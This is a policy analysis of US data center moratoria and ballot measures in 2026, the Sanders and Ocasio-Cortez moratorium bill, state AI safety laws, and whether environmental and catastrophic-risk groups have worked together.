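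Fourteen state legislatures had considered restrictions on data centers by July, but cities and counties had enacted most of the limits in force, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Local bans can be vulnerable to legal challenges. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Hood County twice rejected a moratorium after a state senator warned that the county had no power to impose one. Hill County adopted the first moratorium in Texas in May but dropped it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. San Marcos adopted one in June.

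### The November ballot measures

Voters have been more decisive than legislatures. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum against data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

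On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and sided against data centers in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had 7. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities and bans on data centers above 25 megawatts in four more. A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

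Voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Ruddock reports that political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions of dollars on the midterms and achieved little.

These results weaken Schneier and Sanders's claim that companies can tolerate their losses. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Companies can replace a few rejected sites more easily than a whole state such as Texas.

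Local votes are poor evidence for Masley's argument, though, because a town can control zoning but can't regulate how a company in San Francisco tests its software. Data center rules can displace AI safety rules only in a body that could pass both, such as a state legislature or Congress.

### Did the same states regulate AI models?

The best-known state laws on catastrophic risk from AI come from California, New York and Illinois. The table lists them alongside each state's restrictions on data centers, with Texas for comparison.

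| State | Data centers | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year pause on the largest sites since July 2026; broader act not yet signed | RAISE Act, signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| California | Local bans, including Monterey Park's | SB 53, signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| Illinois | Seven local measures went against data centers in November 2026 | SB 315, signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 |
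| Texas | State halts on grid connections and permits; governor-elect wants a moratorium | A 2025 AI law covers uses such as manipulation and discrimination, not catastrophic risk |

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days for such reports and also protects whistleblowers. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois's law is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

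All three states have regulated AI models and put some restrictions on data centers. But Democrats govern all three and are more willing than Republicans to regulate both, so the overlap doesn't show that one kind of rule led to the other. Ohio and Texas, where data centers mattered most in November's campaigns, aren't among the three.

California and New York enacted their laws on AI models before the first referendum against data centers, so those laws faced little competition from moratoria. Illinois is a better test because its governor signed the strictest of the three laws when opposition to data centers was already high across the country, in the same month that Hochul announced her moratorium. The data center fights didn't prevent the Illinois law, although it might have been stronger without them.

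Hochul's record counts against the substitution argument. In December 2025 the AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote in a headline that she "guts the RAISE Act". When she signed the revised version, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed how closely it matched California's law. She signed it seven months before her moratorium, so the moratorium can't have been her excuse for weakening the act. In September 2026, two months after the moratorium, she announced more requirements on transparency, safety and incident reporting. If the moratorium had satisfied the demand for action on AI, she would have had little reason to add them.

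A real estate newspaper reported this step under the headline *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026). Some of its readers probably concluded that the governor had placed more limits on data center construction. Masley worries about this confusion, but in this case the governor was regulating models and got credit for restricting data centers.

Most of the legislators who voted for New York's moratorium had also voted for the RAISE Act. The state Senate passed the original version of the act by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025. Because the Senate has 63 seats, and allowing for a few that changed hands, at least 39 of the 44 senators who supported the moratorium a year later must have supported both. But a legislator risks little by voting for a bill that almost everyone supports, so these votes don't show which of the two measures the senators would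 have fought for.

### What candidates competed over

Campaigns are better evidence for Masley's view, because candidates have to choose what to emphasize. Two candidates used data centers to look tougher than their rivals. Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* reports that Francesca Hong, a candidate in Wisconsin, advertised that she was the only one in her race to support a one-year moratorium on the largest AI data centers. In Arizona, Kai Newkirk joined a protest against a data center and accused the congressman he was challenging of staying silent.

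Two possible presidential candidates have also been more willing to take a position on data centers than on halting AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna had raced to take the most aggressive position on data centers. Khanna supports a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, a change from his earlier position. But when Axios asked about Senator Sanders's call to halt AI technology itself, Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment and Khanna didn't answer directly. Their caution suggests that a politician can earn a reputation for toughness on AI without taking a position on the models. It doesn't mean they would oppose ordinary safety rules, because stopping AI development is a far more drastic step than requiring audits.

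Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls Senator Sanders one of the few politicians to justify a moratorium in terms of AI safety. During his Senate campaign, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton released a data center plan that included legal liability for chatbots that endanger children. Interest in data centers gave him an occasion to propose a rule about what AI does, though not one about catastrophe.

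Supporters of AI safety rules and opponents of data centers have sometimes backed rival candidates. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a North Carolina primary in which a political committee led by Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee against a challenger endorsed by Senator Sanders. Foushee won narrowly. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety bills, ran for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Candidates differ on many issues, so these contests don't prove that voters had to choose between supporting AI safety rules and opposing data centers.

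Acting on data centers also didn't satisfy voters as easily as Masley assumes. Abbott ordered an audit and then halted permits, but he still lost to a candidate who promised more. In New York, supporters of the broader act kept campaigning after the governor's order. But in both states people were asking for stricter rules on data centers, and those demands could keep a legislature busy for another year without producing a rule on AI models.

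Exit polls can't settle what voters wanted. Stanciuc cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a power bill and a voter afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. A newly elected politician can read the result as a demand for laws on either data centers or AI safety.

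### Congress and the power bill

In September Congress seemed to be doing what Masley feared. Five days after Coxon's public warning, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that AI companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that House leaders had meanwhile scheduled a vote on who pays for data centers' electricity. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, had reached the House floor by September 17. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

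The power bill advanced first, but this is weak evidence that it displaced safety rules. Johnson also opposed a moratorium and warned about competition from China. He was against strict regulation of both data centers and models, so he wasn't using one to excuse inaction on the other. A bill about household electricity costs was also easier to pass because it didn't require legislators to agree on how dangerous AI is.

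Federal safety proposals also became stronger while opposition to data centers was at its height. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June plan by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in July both backed the FRONTIER Act, which would have set national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

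By December, Trahan had revised that bill and two stronger ones had been proposed, though none of the three is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

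This is roughly what we would expect from Carson's remark, but the timing suggests that Coxon's warning is a more obvious cause of the shift. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10, two days after Coxon resigned, that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Data center fights may have made legislators more willing to act on such a warning. The evidence from Congress therefore counts against strong displacement, but it doesn't show that moratoria helped.

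### What companies have promised

AI companies have responded to the fights with promises about power and water. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and would replenish more water than it uses. In February Anthropic promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers. In March the White House brought technology executives to Washington to commit to paying for the electricity their companies use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, says it is committed to working with communities, but warns that a moratorium would ration access to digital services and make the country less competitive.

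These promises are voluntary, though some governments have started to impose similar duties. Texas regulators took steps to keep the cost of data center growth off household bills, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). Public opposition to local data centers kept rising into the summer despite the promises and the new duties.

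The pledges fit Schneier and Sanders's account, because a company can pay more for electricity without changing its models. They would be stronger evidence of displacement if companies had offered them in exchange for weaker safety rules, but nothing suggests they did. Companies had also made voluntary safety promises before data centers became controversial. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks.

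### The Paris and New Delhi summits

The first two summits in a series on AI, at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and later in Seoul, concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025 and widened the agenda to include jobs, culture, investment and the environment. At the summit, the French government and two United Nations agencies launched the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, with more than 90 members, including technology companies. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, told participants that AI's current trajectory was unsustainable.

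Safety had less room on this agenda, and some participants objected. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, made a similar criticism. Britain declined to sign the closing statement, partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security, and the United States also refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

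The environment got more attention at the summit and safety got less, but economic ambition is a more likely reason for safety's decline than concern about AI's footprint. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, much of it for data centers, and promoted the country's nuclear power to the companies that would build them. Organizers who had set safety aside because of AI's footprint would be unlikely to celebrate this investment.

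India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with "people, planet and progress" as its themes. More than 80 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration emphasized access to AI and economic development, and left both safety and energy efficiency to voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. A government with that view would have refused binding safety rules even if nobody had mentioned the environment.

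## Have environmental groups and catastrophic-risk groups worked together?

People can support the same measure for unrelated reasons, without ever meeting. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of American laws that banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers did because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. A moratorium on data centers can likewise draw support from both a farmer worried about well water and a researcher who fears that humans will lose control of AI.

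They are more likely to disagree about when to lift the moratorium. If the company switches to dry cooling and pays for its own power lines, the farmer may be satisfied, but the researcher gains nothing. A law on safety testing might satisfy the researcher but would not help the farmer. They can stay allied by agreeing to keep the moratorium until both get what they want. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez took this approach in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which they announced in March 2026.

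### What is in the moratorium bill

The official purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is to stop data center construction until Congress passes laws that protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". It opens with findings, most of them statements by technology executives and researchers. Six of the first ten are about AI replacing workers. Another comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. Only one is about resources, and it describes a planned data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The findings don't mention water or climate change.

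A second list is meant to show that experts and company leaders have asked for regulation or a pause. It includes the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Also listed is a later appeal, supported by Hinton and Bengio, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favor slowing down if other countries did too, while the bill would stop American construction first.

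The moratorium would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. It would end only after Congress passed laws that met all the conditions in the table and expressly lifted the moratorium.

| Subject | What the laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | Federal officials approve products before release, checking that they are safe and effective and don't threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
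| Workers and wealth | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers; the public gets a share of AI companies' wealth |
| Future data centers | They don't raise electricity bills; they don't worsen climate change or harm the environment; affected communities can reject them; they get no government subsidies; they create union jobs |

Only one of these eight conditions is about what AI systems might do, and only one is about the environment. If Congress passed a strict AI safety law, construction would still have to wait for a law on union jobs, which may be acceptable to people who want a permanent halt.

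The bill would do less about catastrophic risk than its findings suggest. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, though they couldn't upgrade them. They would need federal approval before releasing a product, but that requirement might not apply to a dangerous model used only internally. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on 11 subjects for each site, including water, emissions, noise and wages, but none of the 11 concerns the models companies train there.

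The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computer hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to be comparable on the full set of conditions, so a country with strict AI safety rules but no union requirement might not qualify. The ban would probably apply to almost every country at first.

On June 24, Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has the same findings and conditions. The House sent it to two committees, where it was still pending in late August (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

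### What the sponsors say the bill is for

Sanders has given different reasons for supporting a data center moratorium. When he first endorsed one, in December 2025, he cited AI's effects on employment and children's development, as Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. In February, after Denver announced a moratorium, he began a statement with land, water and electricity costs, then turned to lost jobs and finally to experts' fear that AI could "escape human control".

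A month later he reversed the order. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the bill in its first sentence as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" and puts the environment last in its list of goals. In the same announcement, Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society, but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, not extinction.

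Other supporters in Congress have emphasized catastrophe even less. *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Office of Rep. André Carson, 2026) presents the bill mainly as protection for workers and for families who already face high prices. (Representative Carson is not the Brad Carson who runs Public First Action.) Jobs are the only concern all these statements share, which makes political sense because job loss also ranked highest in the surveys of Americans' fears about AI.

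The best-known critique of the bill is "Pausing isn't policy", which Nat Purser, an advocate at the policy group Public Knowledge, wrote for Asterisk. Purser thinks Sanders is sincere about AI safety, but calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag". She argues that the order of reasons in his public statement shows that the proposal is really driven by opposition to local construction. She also doubts that the halt would work. When Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, construction continued in the rest of the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

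One reader replied on Asterisk's site that Purser had relied on the February statement, although the March announcement opened with the safety of humanity. The reader added that the new ban on chip exports addressed much of her objection about construction abroad and made the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed with that description, but said she had chosen the public statement deliberately and that the bill's working provisions were as much about labor and resources as the statement was. She would prefer export controls to be used separately, for AI safety alone.

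Purser is right about the provisions, since seven of the eight conditions don't concern how AI systems behave. But the February statement is poor evidence of Sanders's motives. He was responding to Denver's decision, so he naturally began with Denver's reasons, and he went on to say that the environment wasn't the only reason for a moratorium.

Another reader defended the mixture of concerns, arguing that people drawn to the bill by worries about the environment or their jobs will hear about catastrophic risk from someone who also takes those worries seriously. The reader compared it to the campaign for more housing in American cities, which includes both free marketers and socialists. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Omaar (2026) sees the same mixture as a sign of bad faith. Omaar works for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, the think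 tank that wants more data centers. She argues that the sponsors started with a moratorium and then gathered "disparate fears" to justify it. The changing order of Sanders's reasons fits her account, but it would also make sense if he has several worries and emphasizes whichever one suits the day's news.

### Environmental groups and the national halt

Environmental groups called for a national moratorium on AI data centers before the Sanders bill existed. In December 2025, Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, led a letter to Congress signed by more than 230 organizations, according to FedScoop. The group sent another letter on June 11, 2026, with more than 520 signers. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) names Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Good Jobs First and several others. Common Dreams, a progressive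 news site, calls Food & Water Watch a key backer of the Sanders bill.

The June letter is mostly about energy, pollution, water and electricity prices. It adds that AI is harming society through "lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration". Food & Water Watch had made a similar argument in March, in *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026). These groups therefore object to AI as well as to data centers, but their objections aren't about extinction or loss of control. Representatives of eight organizations explained their support in the June announcement, and none mentioned either danger.

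On the same day, Food & Water Watch and its partners launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to support state and local campaigns. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) lists the eight groups on its coordinating committee. They work on the environment, health, racial justice, consumer rights and progressive politics, and none is an AI safety organization. The signers named in the announcement of the June letter do not include an AI safety organization either, though the full list of more than 500 could include one.

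Climate campaigners had good reason to oppose data centers even without any contact with people in AI safety. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026), published in the magazine Grist, reports that the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed on the last day of 2025, after the movement lost momentum with Trump's return to office. The network's campaign director, Saul Levin, turned to fighting data centers and runs a group chat with about 350 members. *'A better way to be relevant'* (Colman, 2026) reports that larger environmental groups found "a new rallying cause" in data centers, and a way to raise money.

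Levin comes closer than most to making a catastrophic-risk argument. In May he and the writer Astra Taylor published an essay in The Guardian (2026) that treats local opposition as leverage for AI safety rules. Their concerns about "runaway AI" include lost jobs and authoritarian uses of technology, so they overlap only partly with those of people who fear extinction.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the largest American environmental groups, has taken a different approach. Purser notes that it recently supported a nuclear project for the first time, to power a data center. Its president, Manish Bapna, wrote in November that the backlash reflects both frustration with how companies build data centers and distrust of what the buildings power. In *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* (Bapna, 2026), he argues that both problems "must be tackled in tandem".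 An AI safety group could agree with this argument for reform without supporting any moratorium.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wants a temporary federal moratorium on new data centers. As a reason, *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes how a project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same people's air and water. It cites the Sanders bill and the environmental groups' letter as good examples. AI Now belongs to the field of AI ethics, so its support connects environmentalists with critics of AI's present harms, who have often disagreed with people who warn about extinction.

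The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and National Nurses United, which are both unions, also back the bill. The AAUP says technology should serve "working people—not corporate profit".

Environmental campaigners have sometimes used the same words as AI safety campaigners to mean something else. Dream.Org's petition for the bill, titled *Congress*, asks legislators to "Pause AI" until they have considered climate and communities. PauseAI, a campaign group that fears catastrophe, uses the phrase to mean halting development of the most powerful AI systems.

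In Europe, the campaigns appear to be mainly environmental. Greenpeace International's petition *Break Free from Big Tech* calls for a freeze on very large data centers, citing power, water and the climate. *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (Hale, 2026) reports that in November 2026 protesters in several countries demanded an end to "dirty data centers".

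### Groups that fear catastrophe

PauseAI has made the most direct appeal to environmentalists. Its *Environmental impact of AI* suggests that supporters talk with climate activists about "shared concerns" and organize a joint protest at a data center, which it calls a "game changer". It opens with a quotation from Rupert Read, a former spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement. Its arguments concern energy, water, toxic chemicals and corporate power, and it does not mention PauseAI's main worry, that AI could escape human control.

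PauseAI also claims on the page that data centers emit "billions of tons" of carbon dioxide. The IEA's figures imply about 175 million tonnes a year for data centers of all kinds, so the claim is more than ten times too high. A climate activist who checked it might trust PauseAI less on other subjects. PauseAI uses the page to invite cooperation, but the page isn't evidence that any has taken place.

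Other groups' goals don't determine whether they should support a construction ban in one country. PauseAI US, a separate American organization, campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, also wants an international halt, in which governments would monitor large collections of AI chips, so data centers matter to it mostly as places to inspect. The Sanders bill borrows from the work of the Future of Life Institute, which organized both the 2023 pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence. However, quoting a public letter doesn't require contact with its organizers.

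ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, opposes a national ban on new data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay on its website, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argue that companies could still build superintelligence in existing data centers by improving their algorithms, or move construction abroad. To show how fast algorithms improve, they say OpenAI may have spent roughly $43,000 on training GPT-2, an early language model, while an equivalent model now costs $73. They also call a ban that applies only to the United States "unilateral disarmament". They want an international prohibition on superintelligence, with limits on what is needed to build it that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

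A group's concern about catastrophe doesn't predict its position on data centers. ControlAI warns of human extinction but opposes a national ban on them, while Food & Water Watch leads the campaign for a ban and rarely mentions catastrophe.

Sanders is the clearest link between the two sides. According to Purser, he has talked with Hinton and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, and his main organized support for the bill comes from environmental groups. A politician can take findings from one group and campaigners from another even if the two never plan anything together.

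### Humans First

The best-documented cooperation took place inside a single organization. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction, helped create Humans First to build a popular movement against the power of AI companies. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two CAIS employees incorporated the group in January 2026. Humans First went public in March with a left wing and a right wing.

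Two of its organizers came from climate politics. Jeremy Ornstein had been a key organizer in the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and Alexander McCoy, who led the left wing, was a climate advocate. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting they held that month in a Manhattan church. About 75 people came, including Trump supporters and environmentalists, and some wanted to know whether data centers would raise their electricity bills. In its main campaign at the time, the group asked politicians to refuse donations from AI companies. People could support this whether they cared most about water, jobs or extinction.

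The experiment lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a conservative organization led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. She told the Washington Examiner (2026), in *From effective altruists to MAGA*, that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways". Transformer reports that criticism from influential conservatives also seems to have contributed significantly to the change. The left wing began to form its own organization, and McCoy has since departed.

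Party politics divided Humans First. Nothing in these accounts suggests a split between members who cared about the environment and members who feared catastrophe. It may be easier to sign a statement with political opponents than to run an organization with them. Attack of the Fanboy describes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" that calls for people to stay in control of AI. Its signers include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for President Biden, and more than 40 organizations support it.

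Under Kremer, Humans First has campaigned on both AI models and data centers. In May more than 60 Trump allies signed its letter asking the president to require approval before companies deploy potentially dangerous AI systems, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June the group announced a national day of protest against data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Kremer told The New Republic that the protests mattered because the technology could wipe people out, but she had earlier told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives.

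At one of the protests, on July 18 in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched against a data center planned by CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, a local organizer, had seen a Facebook ad for the day of protest but didn't learn who Kremer was until the day itself. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand with concerns about Humans First's politics. The protesters Transformer's reporter interviewed had varied political views, and few knew much about the group beyond its name. "My focus is on opposing the data center," Spaziani said.

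In this case, local residents cooperated with Humans First, a national group that grew out of the AI safety nonprofit CAIS. The case closely matches the coalition account, because the residents used the group's event for their own cause and don't seem to have adopted its concerns. It is weaker evidence that environmental groups and catastrophic-risk groups are working together, since Humans First is no longer part of CAIS and the residents weren't an environmental organization.

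Spotlight PA reports that more than 800 groups in 49 states oppose about 1,500 planned data centers, and describes their campaigns as separate but simultaneous. With so many local groups, a national organization can easily find people to protest with, and a joint protest in one town is weak evidence of cooperation elsewhere.

### Who pays for the opposition?

Some supporters of the AI industry say the opposition isn't really local. Some accuse rich donors who fear an AI catastrophe of building a fake grassroots movement. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by Jordan Schachtel, makes this charge against Humans First. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, many of whose members worry about AI. Schachtel is also a policy adviser to the advocacy group Innovation Council Action.

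Part of the charge is true. CAIS lent Humans First money to get started. Kremer, who wouldn't give the amount, told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid it. CAIS had received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook cofounder who also invested in Anthropic. Kremer says that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and that he hadn't given to CAIS for several years. The CAIS loan doesn't contradict her first claim, though his earlier donations may have helped CAIS afford it. Transformer had some reason to play down these links, because Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, but it reported them and disclosed the funding in the article.

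Other versions of the charge go beyond the evidence. In *Fake MAGA?* (Berrien), the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, accuses Humans First of using "a leftist network" to set up its protests. Transformer reports a similar complaint, that the group raises money through a progressive platform. Using another movement's tools doesn't show that the movement controls the group. The Washington Examiner cites an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, that effective altruists have spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total includes many kinds of grants and political causes, so it can't be used to estimate how much went to AI safety, let alone to fights over data centers.

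The timing also makes it unlikely that AI safety donors created the wider opposition. At most, they helped one organization join it. More than 230 groups had asked for a national moratorium before CAIS employees incorporated Humans First, and most voters in Heatmap's polls opposed a local data center before Humans First announced its day of protest.

The second accusation is that the money comes from abroad. Amuse on X's *Follow the Money*, a partisan newsletter, blames foreign billionaires and argues that a national moratorium would hurt the United States in the competition for computing power. China might well benefit from a moratorium, but that isn't evidence that China paid for the campaign. The accusation also blurs the difference between a covert operation by a foreign government and a foreign citizen's gift to an American environmental charity, which the law allows.

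Food & Water Watch calls reports that foreign adversaries and the Chinese Communist Party are behind the opposition "laughable". It says people with rising electricity bills don't need anyone to tell them what data centers do. The group would say this whether or not the reports were true, and its argument doesn't rule out that some organization has accepted foreign money, which grant records or payments to organizers could show. Foreign money could explain the whole movement only if it had reached a large share of the 800 local groups, and there appears to be no public evidence that it has.

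The AI industry's political spending is much easier to trace. According to Brookings, the political committee Leading the Future started with $140 million to support candidates friendly to AI, reportedly including $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the investment firm, was among those who called Humans First's use of a progressive fundraising platform "concerning".

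## Should people worried about catastrophe support data center opposition?

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to join the fights over data centers. Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that people in a crisis accept blunt remedies. Chemotherapy makes patients lose hair and muscle, and firefighters sometimes knock down part of a building to contain a fire. If AI safety advocates believe that humanity could die out, he writes, they should tolerate measures with serious side effects.

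Masley also fears an AI catastrophe but suspects that the backlash against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety. Hauser compares data center bans to chemotherapy, which is worth its side effects because it attacks the cancer. The comparison supports bans only if they slow down the AI systems that people worried about catastrophe fear.

### Would local and state bans slow dangerous AI?

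Masley's first reason for doubt is that a company whose project fails in one place will build it in another. A training data center mostly needs power and empty land, and the United States has a lot of both. He says that all the country's data center buildings in 2028 will cover about as much land as Disney World, and that when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. His impression is that the big AI companies seldom fight local opposition and spend little of their revenue on countering it, which suggests that the opposition doesn't worry them much. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* makes the same argument about states, calling their control over data centers "largely an illusion" because if one state refuses a project, another will build it.

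But moving elsewhere gets harder as bans spread. Burke reports in *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback* that more than 150 towns and counties passed bans in July 2026 alone. Five hundred local bans still cover only a small fraction of the country's more than 20,000 counties and municipalities, so state action matters more. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith notes that a data center in Texas would sustain AI progress just as well as one in New York, but he adds that Texas is now pausing data centers too.

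Moving a project can also delay it, which is expensive even if the data center eventually opens. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, built a financial model of data centers and found that how soon a site gets power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. In its example, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center over $500 million during its lifetime. Building abroad is also risky. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) argues that events in the United Arab Emirates that spring undercut companies' assumptions that their plans were viable in the long term, as Maine's moratorium bill did in the United States.

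A ban in a single state would probably still have little effect on AI progress. Masley cites an estimate by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies don't build any of the blocked data centers elsewhere, so the delay would be shorter if they did. Masley doesn't give the calculation behind the estimate, but simple arithmetic shows how the number could be so small.

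Suppose a state would have hosted 1 percent of the computing power that AI companies planned to add in a year. If AI progress depended entirely on new computing power, losing that share would delay the companies by about 1 percent of a year, or 88 hours. If only 6 to 11 percent of the loss carried through to AI's abilities, the delay would be 5 to 10 hours. This is possible if companies protect their most important research from the shortage and continue to improve their algorithms. The delay would also fall in that range if the whole loss carried through but the state would have hosted only about 0.1 percent of the new computing power.

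The same arithmetic gives very different results for a larger group of states. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. If all those states imposed one-year bans and none of the projects moved, American companies would fall 9 to 19 days behind with the discount, but more than five months behind without it. The size of the delay depends mostly on how much AI progress needs new computing power, which experts disagree about. The delay would also be years away, because a ban on permits this year mainly affects data centers that would have opened several years from now.

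Narayanan does not use his estimate to argue for a wider ban. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes an essay in which he and Sayash Kapoor lay out the downsides of such intervention.

### Training sites and inference sites

A ban's effect on safety also depends on which data centers it blocks. Masley estimates that companies train their most advanced models, where most dangerous abilities first appear, at about a dozen campuses. To his knowledge, no local fight has blocked one of them. He thinks this is partly because companies often build training sites far from people who would object, though xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception. Most large AI sites under construction in the United States are within commuting distance of a city, but most of the city's residents would not live near the site.

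If bans mostly block inference sites, AI will become slower and more expensive for ordinary users while companies go on training more powerful models. Masley considers this a bad trade. With less chance to use the models, the public would understand less about AI just as it became more dangerous.

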